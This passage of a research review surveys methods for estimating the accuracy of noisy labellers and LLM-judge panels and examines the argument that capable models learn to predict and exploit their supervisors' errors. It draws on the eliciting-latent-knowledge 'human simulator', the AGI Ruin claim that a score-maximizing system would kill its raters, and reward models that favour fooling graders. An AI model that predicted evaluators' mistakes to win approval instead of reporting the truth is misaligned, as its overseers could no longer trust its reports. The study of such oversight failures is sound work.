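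This can solve the problem of instance-dependent noise only if some cases at a given x are right and others are wrong, because Kruskal's theorem requires every class to occur. That is possible if x is a description such as "long answer", but if x is the complete text of one answer to one factual question, the answer is either right or wrong. Suppose graders approve it 70% of the time. It could be a right answer that they reject 30% of the time or a wrong one that they approve 70% of the time, and no number of independent labels would show which. To learn more, the trainer has to combine different answers and assume that graders err on them at the same rates.

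Some methods find substitutes for the three labels. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) compares each example's label with those of its two nearest neighbours, which works if neighbours usually have the same true class. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, use different labels on the same image. In their example, "blue" and "dolphin" may be independent once we know whether the image shows the sea, so noisy labels for all three can reveal the error rates for "sea". They prove that two such labels are not enough, and that three are enough if conditional independence holds, but not otherwise.

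### Two tests in two populations

When only two supervisors are available, a second population can substitute for a third supervisor. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, considered a new medical test and a standard one, both with unknown error rates. Applying both tests to everyone in one population gives three independent frequencies, but there are five unknowns: the prevalence of the disease and two error rates for each test.

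A second population adds three frequencies. If the tests' error rates are the same in both populations, it adds only one unknown, its own prevalence. There are then six frequencies and six unknowns, and the equations can be solved if the two prevalences differ. If the prevalences are equal, both populations have the same frequencies, so the second adds no information. As with three annotators, there is also a solution with the diseased and healthy groups swapped, which Hui and Walter exclude by assuming that the standard test is better than guessing.

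They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The two populations were 555 people from a school district study and 1,322 people from a sanatorium study. The estimates were as follows.

| | Mantoux test | Tine test |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| False negative rate | 3.4% | 3.1% |

The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% at the sanatorium. As a check, Hui and Walter used results for 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture. The Mantoux test missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the estimated miss rates.

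The culture results support the false negative rates, but not the false positive rates. Hui and Walter suggest that assuming independent errors is reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example uses two skin tests. The example is also easy because the prevalences in the school district and the sanatorium are so far apart. Simply treating the Mantoux test as perfect gave the Tine test an estimated false positive rate of 1.7% from the school district and an estimated false negative rate of 3.4% from the sanatorium.

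A trainer could apply the same method to two graders and two sets of answers, one from a weak model and one from a strong model. This works only if each grader has the same error rates on both sets. If the strong model's wrong answers are more persuasive, the graders will miss a larger share of them, and the equations will give the wrong error rates for the graders.

### When some cases are harder than others

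In Dawid and Skene's model, an annotator has the same error rates on easy and hard cases. Suppose that three annotators are each right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, with equal numbers of both, so their average accuracy is 75%. Their skills are 0.9 and 0.1, so the average product of two votes is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. The three-annotator formula then gives a skill of √0.41 = 0.64, or an accuracy of 82%, which is too high because the formula ignores difficulty.

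GLAD, the "generative model of labels, abilities, and difficulties", gives each annotator an ability α and each case an ease β, which is always positive. The chance of a correct label is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)).

An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a case with an ease of 1 and 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.1. EM can estimate each annotator's ability, each case's ease and the true labels together.

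In GLAD, even the hardest item can only reduce a competent annotator to guessing, so the model can't represent an item that misleads competent annotators more often than not. If 80% of competent graders approve a fluent wrong answer, GLAD will tend to classify it as a right answer that was fairly easy to grade.

GLAD has some known ambiguities. Doubling every ability and halving every ease leaves all the probabilities unchanged, which is harmless because it doesn't affect the labels. Reversing the sign of every ability and swapping the classes also leaves them unchanged, as in the simpler models. It is harder to establish whether anything else is ambiguous, because every new case adds a new unknown. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) describes the identifiability of models with item difficulty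 as unclear. The 2024 review by Ibrahim and colleagues lists no guarantee for GLAD, though a missing proof does not show that the model fails.

A method can work well without such a guarantee. In the review's comparison, a method that uses a confusion matrix for each case as well as for each annotator had the lowest error on Bluebird, 8.3%, against 12.0% for the basic model with EM. It did slightly worse than the basic model on the other two datasets.

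### Panels of language-model judges

Researchers who use language models to label text often combine several judgements of the same text. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) found that small choices, such as how a prompt is worded or which model is used, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend varying the models and prompts, and drawing repeated samples from the same model with the same prompt. They cite work by Doshi and colleagues in which judgements combined across models, prompts and assigned roles came closer to those of human experts.

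These sources of variety are not equally useful for estimating accuracy. Repeated samples from one model resemble the three independent labels that Liu and colleagues require, but the truth about a particular answer doesn't change between samples. Taking more samples therefore only gives a more precise estimate of the judge's approval rate. In the extreme case, a judge always gives the same verdict, so any three of its samples agree and the three-annotator formula gives each a skill of 1, even if the judge is right only 60% of the time.

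Changing the prompt may remove errors caused by its wording, but not those caused by what the model has learned. It is better to use different models as the three annotators, if they don't make the same mistakes. Camuffo and colleagues present their protocol as a way to reduce variation between judgements, and leave the remaining bias to methods that use validation data.

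## When supervisors share the same mistakes

Different language models can still make the same mistakes, for instance because they learned from the same web pages. The methods for estimating accuracy from agreement then give wrong estimates, and the votes may contain no sign of the problem.

### A belief that every judge has picked up

Suppose many judges mark answers to some set of questions, and half of the answers are right. For each answer there is a common belief, Z, about whether it is right. Z matches the truth 70% of the time, for right and wrong answers alike. Each judge reports Z with probability 90% and the opposite with probability 10%, independently of the other judges. A judge's real accuracy is therefore

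0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%.

Two judges agree when both report Z or both report the opposite, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If they were 66% accurate and erred independently, they would agree only 55% of the time. At 82% agreement, the product of any two judges' skills appears to be 0.64, so the three-annotator formula gives each judge a skill of 0.8, or an accuracy of 90%.

Adding judges doesn't expose the error. With four judges there are six products to compare, and all six equal 0.64, as the formula predicts. The Dawid–Skene model fits the votes perfectly because they are independent given a hidden class, but that class is Z. A majority of three judges is right 69% of the time, and with more judges the figure approaches 70% but never exceeds it. When three judges all approve an answer, the model estimates a 99.9% chance that the answer is right, but the true chance is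 70%.

The votes would look the same however often Z, the judges' common belief, matched the truth. If Z is right with probability q, each judge's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8q, so the votes are consistent with any accuracy from 10% to 90%. Assuming that Z is better than a guess only narrows the range to between 50% and 90%. Agreement identifies the hidden factor that the judges share, but treating that factor as the truth is an assumption.

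The estimate in this example is too high for a general reason, which Uebersax published in 1988 and Spencer (2008) restates in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* A latent class model is any model, like Dawid and Skene's, that explains the votes by a hidden class. Suppose the votes depend on the truth only through the hidden class, and each judge does at least as well as guessing at that class. Some wrong answers then belong to the hidden class "right", and judges approve those more often than other wrong answers. The judges' real rate of false approvals is therefore a weighted average of a low rate and a high one. The model reports the low rate, so the real rate cannot be lower than the reported one. In the example, the model reports 10%, but the real rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%. The same argument applies to false rejections.

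### Checks against known answers

Medical researchers use latent class models to evaluate tests for diseases that no perfect test can confirm. A few studies also had the true answers, so we can see how far off the models were.

*Insights into Latent Class Analysis* (Pepe and Janes, 2005) uses results from three hearing tests given to 666 people whose true hearing status was known. It fits the latent class model without the true status, then compares the estimated error rates with the real ones.

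| Hearing test | Sensitivity: model | Sensitivity: true | False positives: model | False positives: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 12.9% | 40.1% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 13.3% | 36.0% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 31.2% | 53.7% |

The model made every test look much better than it was. It also estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, when the true share was 42%. It gave anyone with two or more positive results at least a 78% chance of being impaired. But diagnosing people from two positive results out of three wrongly flagged 42% of those with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing, which is hardly better than the first test alone.

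Pepe and Janes used the true status to test whether the three results were independent given that status, and the data clearly rejected independence. They could not have tested this without the true status, because with only three tests the estimates use all the data and leave none for a check. The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

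Spencer describes a survey in which Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 graduates of the University of Maryland, in three different wordings, whether they had ever received a bad grade there, and then checked the university's records. The latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of the people with a D or an F, but the records showed that it missed 26.2%. For the third question the figures were 1.2% and 25.0%. People who have forgotten a bad grade, or would prefer not to mention it, probably leave it out however the question is worded, so the model's hidden class was closer to people who admit to a bad grade than to people who received one.

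Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a correct answer. Gastwirth and Sinclair applied Hui and Walter's two-population method to 411 American trials for burglary and car theft, treating the judge and the jury as two tests for guilt. They estimated that judges never convicted an innocent defendant, but the standard error was 40 percentage points. Spencer points out that a correct verdict could be one that matches what the defendant did or one that matches what the evidence proves. Judge and jury hear the same evidence, so their agreement is a better measure of the second.

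### Models that let errors depend on each other

The obvious remedy is to include the dependence in the model, since leaving out even one dependent pair can badly distort the accuracy estimates. Suppose two judges are each 70% accurate but always vote the same way, and a third, who errs independently of them, is 80% accurate. The pairwise products of skills appear to be 1, 0.24 and 0.24. The three-annotator formula then gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for each of the first two judges and 62% for the third, who is actually the most accurate.

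Vacek (1985) was among the first to add a covariance between two tests within each disease class, which lets them agree more often than their accuracies imply, but each covariance is another unknown. *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001) notes that standard methods need at least four tests before such a model can be identifiable. Four tests give 15 independent frequencies, and the model has nine unknowns before any covariances. Adding a covariance for each of the six pairs of tests in each class would bring the total to 21 unknowns, so the researcher has to assume that most of the pairs are independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* says that this choice should ideally come from knowledge of how the tests work.

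Another approach gives each case a hidden severity that affects all the tests. A heavy infection, for example, makes every test more likely to be positive. The severity might follow a bell curve, or patients might fall into a few distinct groups. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that the estimated accuracies are sensitive to which distribution is assumed, and that it is usually almost impossible to tell from the test results which one is correct. The common-belief example is an extreme case, because independent judges who are 90% accurate produce exactly the same votes as judges who share a belief and are 66% accurate.

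A small dependence between supervisors' errors doesn't necessarily ruin the estimates. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated two tests whose results both depended on some further characteristic of the patient. Ignoring the dependence generally caused little bias, even when the characteristic had a moderate effect, and including a covariance term worked well when there was bias. The dependence was greatest when the characteristic had only two values and strongly affected both tests. A shared belief that is either right or wrong also has only two values, so the importance of dependence for AI supervisors depends on how strongly their errors are related.

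### How similar language models' errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a public leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models agreed on 60% of their joint mistakes, compared with the 33% expected if each had picked a wrong option at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they agreed on 42%, compared with an expected 13%.

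Models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A few of the joint mistakes may also be errors in the answer key. But neither explanation easily accounts for why agreement varied with who built the models. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

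Kim and colleagues then used models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. A model gained credit for repeating the judge's mistakes and lost credit for being right where the judge was wrong. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the judge's own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

To compare pairs of models with different accuracies, we need to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Let c be the share of cases on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let e be the share expected if their errors were independent. A measure called error consistency is

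κ = (c − e) / (1 − e).

κ is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the models are always right and wrong together. In the common-belief example, c is 82% and e is 55%, so κ is 0.60. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended this measure to use the probabilities models assign to each option and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

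Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. The correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge, even after they controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged. One 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. These results are correlational, and Goel and colleagues say that showing that similarity causes higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

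All of these measurements required knowing the correct answers. A trainer with only the judges' votes can see how often the judges agree, but not how often they are wrong together.

### Effective votes

The benefit of a panel comes from averaging out its members' errors. If k judges make errors with variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation φ, the variance of their average error is

(σ²/k) · (1 + (k − 1)φ).

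With independent errors it would be σ²/k. A correlated panel therefore has the same variance as a smaller panel of independent judges, whose size is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In this formula, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, n_eff is the number of effective votes. As k grows, n_eff approaches 1/φ. The errors in the common-belief example have a correlation of 0.60, so even a thousand judges provide fewer than 1.7 effective votes.

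*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate across nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models together provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 effective votes. At that correlation, a panel of any size could provide no more than about 2.6.

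All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Using only one model from each family didn't help, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of these errors are debatable because the test included many items on which people disagree. But even on the items where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel provided only 2.7 effective votes. People share errors too, and Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset.

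Kohli then tried better ways of combining the votes, on this dataset (MNLI) and three others. The last row of the table shows how accurate a majority vote would have been if the same judges had erred independently. The figures are percentages.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
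| Votes weighted by accuracy, using correct labels | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge, chosen using correct labels | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

Weighted voting gained at most 0.2 points over a simple majority, even with correct labels to set the weights. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a simple majority on two datasets, and at best it closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority's result and the result predicted for independent judges.

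Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can get around the correlation is stronger than the table supports. Giving all the weight to the best judge is also a weighting scheme, and it beats the majority vote by 6.5 points on SNLI. The results do show that these standard methods failed to find such weights. Methods that model the dependence directly might do better, but Kohli tried only one, which weights judges by the correlations between their errors. It closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench and did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

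### Ising models of a panel

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. Let Vⱼ be 1 if judge j approves an answer and 0 otherwise. For answers of true class y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

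exp( Σⱼ hⱼ·Vⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖ·Vⱼ·Vₖ ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of judges, and h and W can differ between the two classes. The number hⱼ describes judge j's own tendency to approve. A positive Wⱼₖ makes judges j and k more likely to approve together, and a negative one makes this less likely. If every W is zero, the judges are conditionally independent.

If W is the same for right and wrong answers, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for the dependence between judges. If W differs between the two classes, the best rule also depends on which judges agree with each other. In one of the paper's examples, two of the three judges disagree on only 7% of answers. For one pattern of votes in which those two disagree, the answer has a 4% chance of being right, but a method that is given each judge's true error rates and treats the judges as independent puts the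 chance at 97%.

Dependence among judges can even be useful. Suppose judges split about evenly on wrong answers but nearly all vote the same way on each right answer, approving half of them and rejecting the other half. Each judge alone is no better than a coin toss, and combining any number of them with a method that assumes independence doesn't help. But near-unanimity indicates a right answer, and Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a rule based on it makes almost no errors when the panel is large.

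That rule works only if someone knows that unanimity indicates a right answer. The votes would be the same if judges were unanimous on wrong answers and split on right ones. People usually settle which class is which by assuming that some judge is better than chance, but here no judge is.

On real data, Balasubramanian and colleagues used six language models as judges and fitted, without correct labels, statistical models to combine their judgments. The more flexible Ising model was 90% accurate at judging whether a passage answered a question, compared with 82% for weighted voting that assumes independent errors. It was also more accurate at detecting toxic comments (79% compared with 72%) and faulty summaries (68% compared with 61%). Several of the judges were the same models that Kohli used, which is further reason to think that more may be learned from correlated panels.

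But these gains don't extend to the common-belief example. Independence is a special case of the Ising model, and a model of independent judges with 90% accuracy already fits those votes perfectly, so the extra flexibility doesn't help the method identify the correct account. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove what the best rule can do when the model's parameters are known, but leave open when fitting the model to unlabelled votes will find that rule.

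### Separating quality from what else the judges respond to

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that judges' scores depend on the true quality of an answer and on other hidden factors, called confounders, such as its length. The version of its method for numerical scores takes the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores and splits it into two parts. The first has few nonzero entries and represents direct links between particular judges, while the second can be explained by a few hidden factors. The paper proves that the second part reveals how strongly each judge responds to each factor, under conditions that include the factors being independent and of different strengths.

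For yes-or-no judgements, the method looks for three groups of judges that are independent of one another once both the quality and the confounder are known. With one confounder, there are four kinds of answer, such as good and long, or bad and short. Three-way agreement between the groups reveals how the judges vote on each kind, much as it reveals confusion matrices in the Dawid–Skene model.

Neither calculation shows which factor is quality. By default, CARE assumes that quality is the factor that produces the most shared variation between judges. If the judges respond more to length than to correctness, CARE will label length as quality and treat correctness as the confounder. In the common-belief example, it would choose Z, because Z is the only factor the judges share. Zhao and colleagues suggest two alternatives for when the default may fail. One is to choose the factor that influences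 all the judges about equally, but a widely shared mistake would also influence them this way. The other is to use a small set of answers that people have rated.

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small language models. The version for numerical scores had the lowest error on all six datasets with such scores. Its largest improvement over majority voting was 26.8%, but on that dataset it was only 9% better than a simple average of the scores. One of the two versions was the most accurate method on five of the six datasets with two-way choices. However, the choice of version mattered, and someone without correct labels would not know which to trust. On a dataset of preferences between online comments, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for majority voting.

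CARE also helped against some answers designed to fool the judges. Majority voting accepted 67% of wrong answers that used the phrase "Thought process:", and CARE accepted none. With the word "Solution", the rates were 56% and 37%. The default assumption seems to have been good enough on most of these datasets, but knowing that requires the correct labels.

### What disagreement alone can rule out

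Some conclusions about judges' accuracy hold whether or not their errors are independent. If two judges give different verdicts on the same answer, at least one of them is wrong. Two judges who disagree on 30 of 100 answers must therefore make at least 30 errors between them, so they cannot both be more than 85% accurate.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this idea into a general check. The user sets a standard, such as being right more than half the time on each type of case. A program then works out, for every possible number of cases of each type, how many each judge could have marked correctly. If there is no possibility in which all the judges meet the standard, at least one of them must be failing it, though the check does not show which.

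The paper's example shows how weak such a check can be. GPT-4 and the researchers who created the MT-Bench benchmark, whose majority view counted as a single grader, compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers from the benchmark and chose A, B or a tie. GPT-4 chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, and the researchers' totals were 4, 18 and 3. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that no answer key would let both graders be right more than half the time on all three labels, but the published counts allow one. If the key had 4 As, 16 Bs and 5 ties, GPT-4 could have got 3, 10 and 5 of them right and the researchers 4, 16 and 3. Each grader did fall below half on one label when measured against the majority vote of a separate group of human experts, but the graders' votes alone don't prove that either did.

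In the common-belief example, about 10% of a large panel dissents on almost every answer. On each answer, either the 90% are right or the 10% are. The judges' average accuracy must therefore be between 10% and 90%, which is the identified set found earlier. The check rules out an average accuracy of 95%, but it cannot distinguish 90% from 66%. If the judges never disagreed, the check would rule out nothing, even if they were wrong every time.

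## The argument that a strong model will learn the supervisor's errors

The results so far concern what a trainer can work out from a supervisor's labels. Training a student on those labels raises a further question, which is what the student will learn when predicting the supervisor and reporting the truth are different things. A well-known argument in AI safety holds that a capable student will learn to predict the supervisor, mistakes included. It has four premises:

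1. Human judgements contain regular, predictable errors.
2. A capable model can represent both what is true and what the supervisor will say.
3. Training rewards the model for matching the supervisor's labels.
4. Where the truth and the supervisor's answer differ, predicting the supervisor's answer matches the labels better.

Training therefore favours a model that predicts the supervisor over one that reports the truth.

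Eliezer Yudkowsky summarizes this argument in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He calls raters' errors "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the best predictive account of their answers includes the errors. That account also predicts the higher scores raters will give when they are fooled. He adds that a system that learned this account perfectly, and then sought the highest scores, would kill the people who assign them. This last step depends on how powerful the system is, but the rest of the argument doesn't need it, since a model that only answers questions can also learn its supervisor's errors.

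### The direct translator and the human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's defences. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the vault carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. In some sequences, someone steals the diamond and tampers with the camera so it still shows the diamond in place. To predict that video correctly, the AI must represent the tampering in some form.

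The developers therefore add a second component, the reporter, which reads the AI's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases that people can judge. Two very different reporters could result:

- The **direct translator** converts the AI's own representation of the situation into human terms. It reports that the diamond is gone.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. It reports that the diamond is safe.

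The two reporters give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If people make a mistake in the training data, the human simulator reproduces it and so fits the labels better. If they make none, both fit equally well, and the labels do not determine which one training will produce.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set mistakes aside. They think developers could plausibly reduce the error rate until the training set contains no errors, and that a method able to produce the direct translator from perfect labels would probably tolerate a few. That tolerance helps less when the same error recurs, because each repetition favors the human simulator over the direct translator.

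Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove formal versions of both cases in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider agents that always give the answer with the highest expected reward, where the reward depends on an evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every such agent predicts the evaluator and is therefore dishonest. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally successful agents may still produce one that predicts the evaluator. Suppose an engineer correctly labels every snippet of code in a training set but would miss certain subtle bugs elsewhere. The labels fit both "this code is correct" and "the engineer would call this code correct".

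The first theorem's conclusion is certain because the theorem assumes perfect optimisation. An agent that maximises the evaluator's approval in every case has to predict the evaluator's mistakes, almost by definition. Real training only approximates perfect optimisation, so the theorem does not establish how many of those mistakes a trained agent will learn.

### Evidence that human errors are regular

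*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports inconsistent judgements in two public datasets of human ratings. In one, the same person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

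Swings like these might cancel out over many raters, so the argument depends on whether they tend in one direction, as they did in the harm ratings. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts.

Nobody knows the true harmfulness of these prompts, so the gap doesn't show that the inconsistent raters were wrong. Part of the gap may also arise because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering the ratings would improve a reward model, which learns to predict people's ratings and then replaces the human raters during RLHF.

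*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did have correct answers to compare with. It gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew would usually but not always be right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online without using AI. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

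The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Their final accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. They would have scored 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and had taken this as support for it. The suggestions may have failed to help because many were poor. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

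Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more messages with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers suggest that many relied on their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't. This raises the combined score but provides no check on the model where the person knows less.

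Here the errors do have a predictable direction, because people lean towards what the model has said. But the participants were not experts, and Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better checking procedures.

Other claims about raters' errors remain hypotheses. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, so that averaging would not remove the shift. It proposes a test but reports no data. MIRI's list also claims that raters' errors are compactly describable. "People lean towards the model's answer" is a compact description of one error, but neither experiment shows that most human errors have one.

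### Whether a model can represent both answers

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) used questions that trigger well-known reasoning errors. One describes Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people choose the second, although it cannot be more likely than the first. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with the typical mistake and had a language model score both for bias. GPT-5.2 gave the mistake the higher bias score in 98% of pairs. On a much larger set of questions, a small open model, corrected with some labelled examples, did so in 82% of pairs.

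These results support the premise that one model can represent both the truth and a person's likely error. But psychologists have written about these particular errors for decades, and language models learn from that writing. An error peculiar to one supervisor would be harder to anticipate, and a model might have to learn it from the labels. On some questions, the model may also have no better idea of the truth than its supervisor does, so it would have no more accurate answer for training to suppress.

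### How much better the errors fit

The long-answer grader shows how large the advantage in fit can be. Suppose that half the answers are short and half are long, and that 60% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones are right. As before, the grader's only mistake is to pass half of the long wrong answers. Suppose the student can already tell right answers from wrong ones, and consider two ways it could predict the grader's verdicts.

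The first way to predict the grader's approvals uses correctness alone and treats the grader's mistakes as random noise. Of every 100 wrong answers, 40 are short and 60 are long. The grader passes none of the short ones and half of the long ones, or 30 in total, so the student gives every wrong answer a 30% chance of approval. The second way also uses length, so the student gives short wrong answers a 0% chance and long wrong answers a 50% chance.

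A common penalty in training is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to the label that occurred. With logarithms to base 2, the average loss is 0.44 bits per answer for the first way and 0.30 for the second. Over 10,000 labels, the difference of 0.14 bits per answer adds up to about 1,400 bits, so the labels are about 2¹⁴⁰⁰ times more probable under the account that includes the grader's weakness.

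In Horter and colleagues' main experiment, the language model learned the supervisor's errors. They simulated raters who preferred the typical mistake to the correct answer in three of every four comparisons. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to fine-tune a language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model's accuracy on the test questions fell from 42% to 2%. When the simulated raters preferred the mistake only half of the time, its accuracy after fine-tuning was 48%.

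The researchers then gave less weight to comparisons in which a judge model flagged the preferred answer as biased. With the same three-to-one labels, accuracy rose to 68%. The gain depended on how accurately the judge detected each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method beat standard training by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds on which its accuracy was close to chance, the gain was at most one point. The improvement therefore came from information that the raters' labels did not contain.

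### What robustness to noisy labels shows

Critics answer that neural networks can learn from very noisy labels, as Rolnick and colleagues' networks did with handwritten digits. If the same holds for human feedback, biased raters should reduce performance only slightly. Defenders reply that the correct digit was still the most common label in those experiments. They worry about cases where the rater's most likely verdict is wrong. Horter and colleagues' three-to-one labels are such a case, and the standard method failed almost completely on them.

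The critics also point out that labelling 1s as 7s 20% of the time is a regular, easily described error too. If networks learned such errors, accuracy should fall steadily as the percentage rises, but it stays high until 1s are labelled 7 almost as often as they are labelled 1.

However, accuracy is a poor guide to what the network has learned. When shown an image of a 1, a network that has learned this error perfectly will assign 80% probability to the label "1" and 20% to "7". Its most likely label is still correct, so the error shows only in the probabilities.

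Whether a minority error matters depends on what developers do with the student. If they use only its most likely label, the error does no harm. In RLHF, they use the predicted score to train another model. Suppose a grader passes 30% of long wrong answers and no short wrong ones, and a reward model has learned this exactly. The most likely verdict on any wrong answer is still "reject". But when a model cannot find the right answer, a long wrong answer gets an average score of 0.3 and a short one gets 0, so training on that score will encourage long wrong answers.

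Counting shared mistakes doesn't measure how much a student has imitated its supervisor, either. Suppose there are two possible answers to each question and the supervisor is right 60% of the time. The student agrees with the supervisor on 90% of the questions the supervisor gets right and on 70% of those it gets wrong. The student is then wrong on 6% + 28% = 34% of all questions, and the 28% are mistakes it shares with the supervisor. Imitation may not explain all of these shared mistakes, because some questions are hard for both models, and the student might have got many of them wrong even after training on correct labels. Experiments therefore need a student trained on correct labels for comparison.

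### What prior knowledge would have to do

Another reply is that the student may already have a well-developed way of answering correctly, because developers train it on an enormous amount of text before it sees any of the supervisor's labels. Fine-tuning might then teach it to do the task correctly, even though reproducing the supervisor's errors would fit the labels slightly better. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, because translating what the AI already represents may be the most natural way to answer.

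*Article Review*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains a related objection. Training strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded answers, rather than searching all possible policies for the one that earns the most reward. A flaw in the reward therefore need not lead to a policy that exploits the flaw.

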